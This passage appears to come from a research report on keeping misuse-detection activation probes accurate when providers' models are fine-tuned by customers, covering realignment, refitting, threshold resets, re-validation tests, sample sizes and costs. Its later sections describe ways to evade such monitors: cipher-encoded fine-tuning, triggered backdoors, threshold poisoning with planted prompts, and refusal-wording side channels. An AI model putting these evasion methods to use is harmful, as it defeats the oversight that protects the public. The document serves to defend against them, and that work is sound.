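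The obvious remedy is to realign the activations and then reset the threshold on the mapped scores. Neither Duan's paper nor Shire and Kim's main results include a test of this combination. Resetting the threshold should correct the false-positive rate however the map has changed the scores, if the prompts used to set it are representative. After Procrustes realignment, the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case, so most of the remaining error appears to come from a shift or stretch in those scores.

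Nobody has shown how much detection the combination would recover. A useful experiment would take variants on which AUROC has clearly fallen, set every threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and compare the share of harmful prompts caught by the frozen, realigned and refitted probes. The experimenter should use different prompts to fit the map and to set the threshold. With only 1,000 prompts and a small λ, a ridge map can reproduce the old activations of those prompts almost exactly. Their scores would hardly change, so the new threshold would be close to the old one, even if the map worked much worse on new prompts.

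### Refitting on labelled prompts

To refit a probe, the provider runs its labelled prompts through the variant and fits new weights, input scaling and a new threshold. Whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on which model receives it, so a provider that kept its training set can reuse it for every variant and may need no new labels. The extra work compared with resetting the threshold is mostly computation. The Anthropic bioweapons probe described earlier was trained on about 70,000 prompts, 70 times as many as in a threshold reset that uses 1,000. A host that obtained its probe from another company may not have the training set. Probes applied to replies are harder to refit, because a variant may produce replies unlike those already labelled.

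A probe doesn't need refitting if only its threshold is wrong. Shire and Kim refitted probes across the layers of several updated models whose false-positive rates had moved off target. The median gain in AUROC was 0.002, or 0.006 for updates from a base model to its chat version. AUROC fell much more in Duan's benchmark, where refitting recovered nearly all of the median probe's loss. Comparing AUROC before and after fine-tuning can therefore help a provider decide whether to refit the probe or only reset its threshold.

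### Frozen, realigned and refitted probes on OLMo-3

OLMo-3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published checkpoints from each stage of training so that researchers can follow a probe from one stage to the next. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous submission to a 2027 conference, is the most direct comparison of repairs. According to Shire and Kim's summary, it compared frozen probes, realigned probes and probes refitted at each stage as OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Realignment without labels closed much of that gap, but it sometimes performed worse than refitting, and sometimes worse than the frozen probe.

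This result is less favourable than Duan's, and it comes from a stricter comparison that included detection at a 1% false-positive rate. It also suggests that a provider should compare the two probes before replacing a frozen one with a realigned one.

Studies of other properties fit the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage were within about 4° of one another. The base models' directions were about 44° and 34° away from these, respectively. If a probe had been trained on the base model and then frozen, most of its misalignment would have come from supervised fine-tuning and very little from the later stages.

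Realignment may work less well than refitting because it reproduces the old probe, including its mistakes, whereas a refitted probe can use a clearer signal in the new model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, however many labels the researchers used to fit them. If harmfulness behaves the same way, a perfect realignment would return a probe to its original accuracy, while a refit could exceed it. Tsatsos's results suggest this, since the newly fitted probes did better on every successor model than the original probes had done on the base models.

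Changing which tokens a probe reads may sometimes work better than repairing it. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes for the authorship of a text on six model families, including the earlier OLMo 2. Probes that read the text's own tokens transferred from base to post-trained models with little loss, on average at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. For a probe with a d′ of 2.8, a loss of 0.15 would reduce detection at a 1% false-positive rate from 68% to 63%. Probes at the last position, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partly. In four of the six families, even probes refitted there were less accurate on at least one set of texts after post-training. If misuse probes behave similarly, a provider whose last-token probe keeps failing might gain more from a probe that averages over the tokens of the user's message than from repairing the old one again.

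These training stages change a model more than most customers would, and customers usually start from a checkpoint that has already gone through them. Shire and Kim also summarise *The Base Case*, a submission that tested probes on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. *The Base Case* found that updating an already post-trained model changed the false-positive rate at that threshold less than updating a base model. It also found that resetting the threshold worked only when the benign prompts came from the same population used to check the original threshold. Customers may therefore need milder repairs than the OLMo-3 comparisons suggest, although Duan's adapters, which were also trained on chat models, caused large losses in AUROC.

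## What would re-validating every customised variant require?

None of these repairs can start until someone has measured the probe on the customer's variant. OpenAI and Microsoft already test every fine-tuned model before the customer can deploy it, but their publicly described tests cover the model's replies, not a probe.

### What providers say they do

According to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI assesses each finished model in 13 categories, such as illicit advice, self-harm instructions and violence. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many test examples fail. It also rejects some training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports an "unsafe training file" error even though OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged none of the examples. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its deprecation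 schedule, existing customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down with their base models eight days later.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar process for the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models that the company hosts. Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and blocks deployment if too much of the output is harmful. It keeps only a record of whether the model is deployable.

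Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini 2.5 describes an optional quality evaluation for customers, but no safety test of the tuned model. Google does run automated safety classifiers on traffic, and Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters that operate independently of the model. On Amazon Bedrock, a custom model is ready to use once training succeeds, according to AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob*. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up alerts for jailbreak prompts in training files. Neither document rules out a safety test by Amazon itself.

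Anthropic offered fine-tuning of one small model through Bedrock. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) claimed that the company's technique preserved the model's "low risk of harmful outputs", but described no test of individual variants. The model left Bedrock on 10 September 2026, according to a personal blog, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*.

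The OpenAI and Microsoft guides don't mention activation probes, and neither do Google's pages on tuning, filters and abuse monitoring or Anthropic's announcement. A provider might re-validate its probes without disclosing it. Kramár and colleagues report that Google runs misuse probes on public versions of Gemini. Google also sells fine-tuning of Gemini, but neither their paper nor the tuning guide makes clear whether those probes also run on tuned models.

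A test of a variant's replies can't replace a test of the probe, or vice versa. A variant that refuses every harmful test prompt would pass OpenAI's assessment even if a probe on it had stopped working. Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* summarises an anonymous study of compressed models, which found that a stable probe AUROC doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

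### A procedure for each variant

Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim recommend re-validating a probe at its operating point after every update. They also point to a precedent in computer security, where a researcher named Berlin recalibrates a detector on benign samples at each release. The procedure proposed below combines these recommendations with the experimental results, but nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

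Every new or retrained adapter needs a full check before customers can use it, even if it was retrained on the same data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two base models and found that changing only the random seed affected how harmful their replies were. The study did not test probes, but Duan's retrained adapters also differed slightly in how much they damaged the probes.

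One training job can produce several variants. OpenAI saves the checkpoints from the last three passes over the data as usable models. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the result after a safety evaluation, or copy a model elsewhere and train it further. Each variant has different weights and needs its own check. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a reinforcement-learning service that opened in preview on 15 September 2026. A model trained with it would also need its own check, and Duan's benchmark did not cover that kind of training.

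Re-validation takes much less work when the provider merges an adapter that has already passed, because Duan found almost no difference between merged and run-time adapters. The provider could rescore 100 prompts and confirm that the scores match apart from rounding. If the merged model is also compressed, a full check is safer.

When the provider replaces the released model, it has to validate or refit the probe on the new model before checking every adapter that customers move to it. A changed chat template also requires a full check, even though the weights stay the same, because it alters the tokens around each message, and a probe that reads the last token may be reading part of the template. Configuration changes also matter, and some of the public updates that Shire and Kim studied changed the model's vocabulary size or how it encodes word positions.

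The provider would run four groups of prompts through the variant and compare the results with the released model's, using the deployed threshold throughout. The limits here are illustrative and assume a target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Prompts | What to measure | Passes if | First step after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign requests | false-positive rate | it stays between 0.5% and 2% | reset the threshold, then measure detection again |
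| Benign requests that resemble attacks | false-positive rate | it less than doubles | refit the probe with more such prompts |
| Harmful requests, by category | true-positive rate | no category falls by 10 points | refit the probe |
| Long conversations, benign and harmful | both rates | both meet the limits above | refit the probe on long examples |

Google Cloud similarly advises customers configuring its content filters to use separate sets of harmful and benign prompts, to measure how much the configuration catches and how often it blocks something harmless. For a misuse check, the harmful prompts must also stay private.

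After any repair, the provider should repeat the check on prompts not used in the repair. If the refitted probe still fails, the provider has to use one of the fallbacks discussed below. If the probe's performance falls sharply in one category while the others stay level, the provider has reason to hold the variant back and inspect its training file, because the fall could be a sign of deliberate evasion.

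The provider also needs to record which version of the test each variant passed. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a new failure comes from a change in the model or in the test. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had passed the safety evaluation, but a later model fine-tuned on the same dataset, with the same seed and settings, had failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

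A probe that reads only the prompt is easier to retest than a model's replies in one respect, because it involves no random sampling. The same weights and prompt give the same score, apart from rounding differences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that randomly sampling replies made safety measurements less repeatable.

This procedure tests for accidental drift. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an attack in which both the training data and the finished model look harmless, and dangerous abilities appear only under a trigger that the attacker knows. A fixed set of test prompts is unlikely to contain that trigger.

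### How many prompts are enough?

If the true false-positive rate is 1%, a probe will flag about 10 of 1,000 random benign prompts. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1, and the 95% range runs from 4 to 17. If the true rate has doubled to 2%, the expected count is 20 and the range is 12 to 29. The ranges overlap, so a count of 15 could easily come from either rate.

Suppose the provider fails any variant on which the probe flags at least 16 of the 1,000 prompts. This rule wrongly fails about 5% of variants whose rate is still 1%, and it catches about 85% of those whose rate has doubled. To distinguish a rate p₀ from a rate p₁ with chosen error rates, the number of prompts needed is approximately

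n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²

Here z_α is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, the share of unchanged variants wrongly failed, and z_β is the same for β, the share of changed variants missed. With p₀ = 1% and p₁ = 2%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Variants at 1% wrongly failed | Variants at 2% caught | Benign prompts needed |
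|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | about 800 |
| 5% | 95% | about 1,550 |
| 1% | 95% | about 2,130 |
| 1% | 99% | about 3,100 |

At the strictest of these standards, the provider would fail a variant if the probe flags 44 or more of the 3,100 prompts, or 1.4%. The cutoff must be below 2% because a probe with a true rate of exactly 2% would fall below a 2% cutoff about half the time. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with the same error rates takes about 6,300 prompts.

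Running the same stored prompts through both models removes some of the noise from the comparison. Suppose the probe flags 10 prompts on the released model. On the variant, three of them drop below the threshold and 14 others rise above it. If prompts were equally likely to cross in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the change is probably real. But reusing the prompts doesn't make the set of 1,000 more representative of live traffic. With a smaller set, the provider can use Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check instead of counting flags.

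The provider must calculate the number of harmful prompts separately. Suppose a probe catches 75% of one category on the released model, and the provider wants to detect a fall to 65%. If we treat the 75% as exact, the formula gives about 125 prompts for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With ten categories and independent errors, however, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each gives an unchanged variant a 40% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the chance to 0.5% in each category brings the total back to about 5%. The provider then needs about 230 prompts per category to detect the fall 80% of the time, or 360 to detect it 95% of the time.

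Even a test that wrongly fails only 1% of unchanged variants would fail 100 out of 10,000. Retesting those 100 on a second, independent set would leave about one wrongly failed. The retest would also wrongly pass about 1% of the variants that had correctly failed, which is a small loss.

### The cost for 10,000 adapters

If prompts average 200 tokens, checking 10,000 adapters with 1,000 prompts each means processing 2 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so the total is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 22 hours, or 8 seconds per adapter.

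The next table applies the same assumptions to larger checks. The second row combines 3,100 benign prompts with 360 harmful ones in each of ten categories. The last row includes the extra attention computation that long prompts need, assuming 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each.

| Prompts per adapter | Tokens per prompt | Total tokens | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 2 billion | 22 hours |
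| 6,700 | 200 | 13.4 billion | 6 days |
| 100 long conversations | 20,000 | 20 billion | 12 days |

Running the 6,700 short prompts and the 100 long ones would take about 18 days on one processor. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is around $1,300, or 13 cents per adapter. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly nine times as much. These estimates leave out the time to load each adapter, but the processor can stop at the layer the probe reads, which would save about half the work for a probe in the middle of the model.

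Refitting would take more compute if many probes failed. About half of Duan's harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC after fine-tuning. If half of the 10,000 variants needed a new probe, and each fit used 70,000 prompts of 200 tokens, the processor would run for about 32 days. A company with thousands of processors could still manage that. It would probably be harder to maintain thousands of private, correctly labelled prompts and decide what to do with the variants that fail.

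### Customers whose ordinary requests look harmful

A probe could pass every test on general prompts and still be unusable for a hospital or a security company, because the customer's harmless prompts may get high misuse scores on any model, including the released one.

To find out whether the adapter or the subject is responsible, the provider can run the customer's benign prompts through both models. The following false-positive rates are invented:

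| | Released model | Customer A's variant | Customer B's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benign prompts | 1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Customer's own benign prompts | 8% | 9% | 20% |

Both variants pass on general prompts. Customer A's false alarms come almost entirely from the subject matter of its prompts, and refitting the probe on the variant with the original training prompts would probably not help. For customer B, the adapter has more than doubled the false-alarm rate on the requests its staff send.

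Giving a customer its own threshold reduces false alarms, but the probe then detects fewer harmful prompts. The probe used in earlier examples has an average score of 0 on benign prompts and 2.8 on harmful ones, a standard deviation of 1 for each, and a threshold of 2.33. If a security company's benign prompts average 1.2, the probe flags 13% of them. Raising the threshold to 3.53 reduces this to 1%, but detection of harmful prompts falls from 68% to 23%. Keeping the old threshold and sending flagged prompts to a text classifier may work better. If the classifier uses 25% as much computation as the guarded model, checking the flagged 13% adds only about 3% to the computation for benign prompts.

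Setting a threshold on the customer's live traffic is also risky because some of it may be misuse. In a test, Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. The reset threshold then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score and the ten planted prompts have the highest scores, the threshold equals the score of the lowest-scoring planted prompt. A customer can plant prompts in its own traffic, so someone has to remove the harmful ones from a sample before the provider uses it.

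Privacy rules limit what the provider can sample. Under the default rules for Google's own models, Google Cloud may log prompts only after an automated classifier has detected suspicious activity, and customers with a master agreement are exempt. These logs leave out ordinary requests, so the provider can't use them to estimate a false-positive rate. Google can log more for some of the most capable models. It may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), and it logs all of them for partner models that it designates "Advanced AI", with opt-outs for some approved projects. At 100 requests a day, 30 days would yield 3,000 prompts, about enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%. But Google states that it won't use these logs to train any model, which seems to rule out refitting a probe on them. It is less clear whether Google could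 use them to set a threshold.

Other services keep even less. Microsoft says models on its serverless service do not store prompts or outputs, and the service's optional content filter works in real time. Without storing text, a provider could still run a random 1% of requests through both the variant and the released model as they arrive, and keep only the two probe scores. These pairs would show whether the adapter had shifted the scores on the customer's traffic, but not which requests were harmless. This is a suggestion, not a documented practice, and a customer might object even to the provider keeping scores.

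The training file is another source of customer prompts. OpenAI's guide tells customers to include the prompts they expect in their application, "as realistic as possible", and to hold some examples back for evaluation. A fine-tuning service could score these held-back examples on both models while the job is running, then discard them. The variant has not trained on them, so they should resemble new requests. But a small file would reveal only large problems. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. If a probe flags none of 50 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. Because the customer writes the examples, the provider also shouldn't use them to set a threshold without checking them.

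### Fallbacks when the probe fails

If a probe fails on a variant, or the provider is still checking whether it works there, the provider can run the frozen probe on an unmodified copy of the released model. Every prompt goes to both the variant, which writes the reply, and the copy, which only supplies activations for the probe. The probe gives the same scores as it would on the released model, so the provider does not have to re-validate it for each adapter. The kinds of requests particular to a customer can still cause false alarms.

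The copy needs an extra forward pass, which runs the prompt through the model's layers once more. It can't reuse the variant's intermediate results because the adapter has changed them. But it doesn't generate a reply, and it can stop at the probe's layer. Suppose a request has 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 reply tokens, and the probe sits halfway up an 8-billion-parameter model. The variant performs about 24 trillion operations and the copy 8 trillion, so the fallback adds a third to the computation. If the probe also has to check the reply, the fallback adds half. Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost.

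Run-time adapters make this option easier to deploy, because the machine already holds the released model's weights and can process the prompt once with the adapter switched off. A merged variant needs a separate copy of the released model in memory, though one copy can serve many variants.

A provider that controls the training could avoid the second pass by letting adapters change only the layers above the probe, since those layers can't affect its scores. But this restriction might give customers a worse model.

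The other fallback is a separate text classifier. OpenAI offers a free one, described in its *Safety best practices*. Google suggests filtering with a second, faster Gemini model, but warns that this adds cost and latency. A text classifier can read the variant's reply as well as the prompt, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent.

Both fallbacks can miss misuse when a variant has learned an encoding that the original model can't decode. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes one attack in which the customer trains the model on poetry that hides a message in the last word of each line. The variant can decode a request for a weapon from text that the unmodified copy and the text classifier process only as a poem. Only the variant's own activations are likely to represent the hidden request, which is why the study ran its probes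 on the fine-tuned models.

The copy is better to probe when the request is in plain language and the customer has trained the variant to hide such requests from the probe. That training doesn't change the copy's weights, so a probe on the copy should still detect the request, though no study seems to have tested this. A provider could run validated probes on both models and block a request if either score is too high. If each probe flags 1% of benign prompts, the two together would flag between 1% and 2%.

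A variant can also leak information through the wording of its refusals. The study of cipher attacks cites work in which a model answers a harmful multiple-choice question with "I refuse" if the answer is A and "I'm sorry" if it is B. A classifier that is given only the reply would label both as refusals. The question is in plain language, so a probe on the copy might flag it, but the researchers did not test their probes against this attack.

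If a customer's training file appears to teach an encoding and the probe on that variant has failed validation, neither fallback offers much protection. The safest course would be to withhold the variant until a refitted probe passes validation on both harmful and harmless encoded requests.
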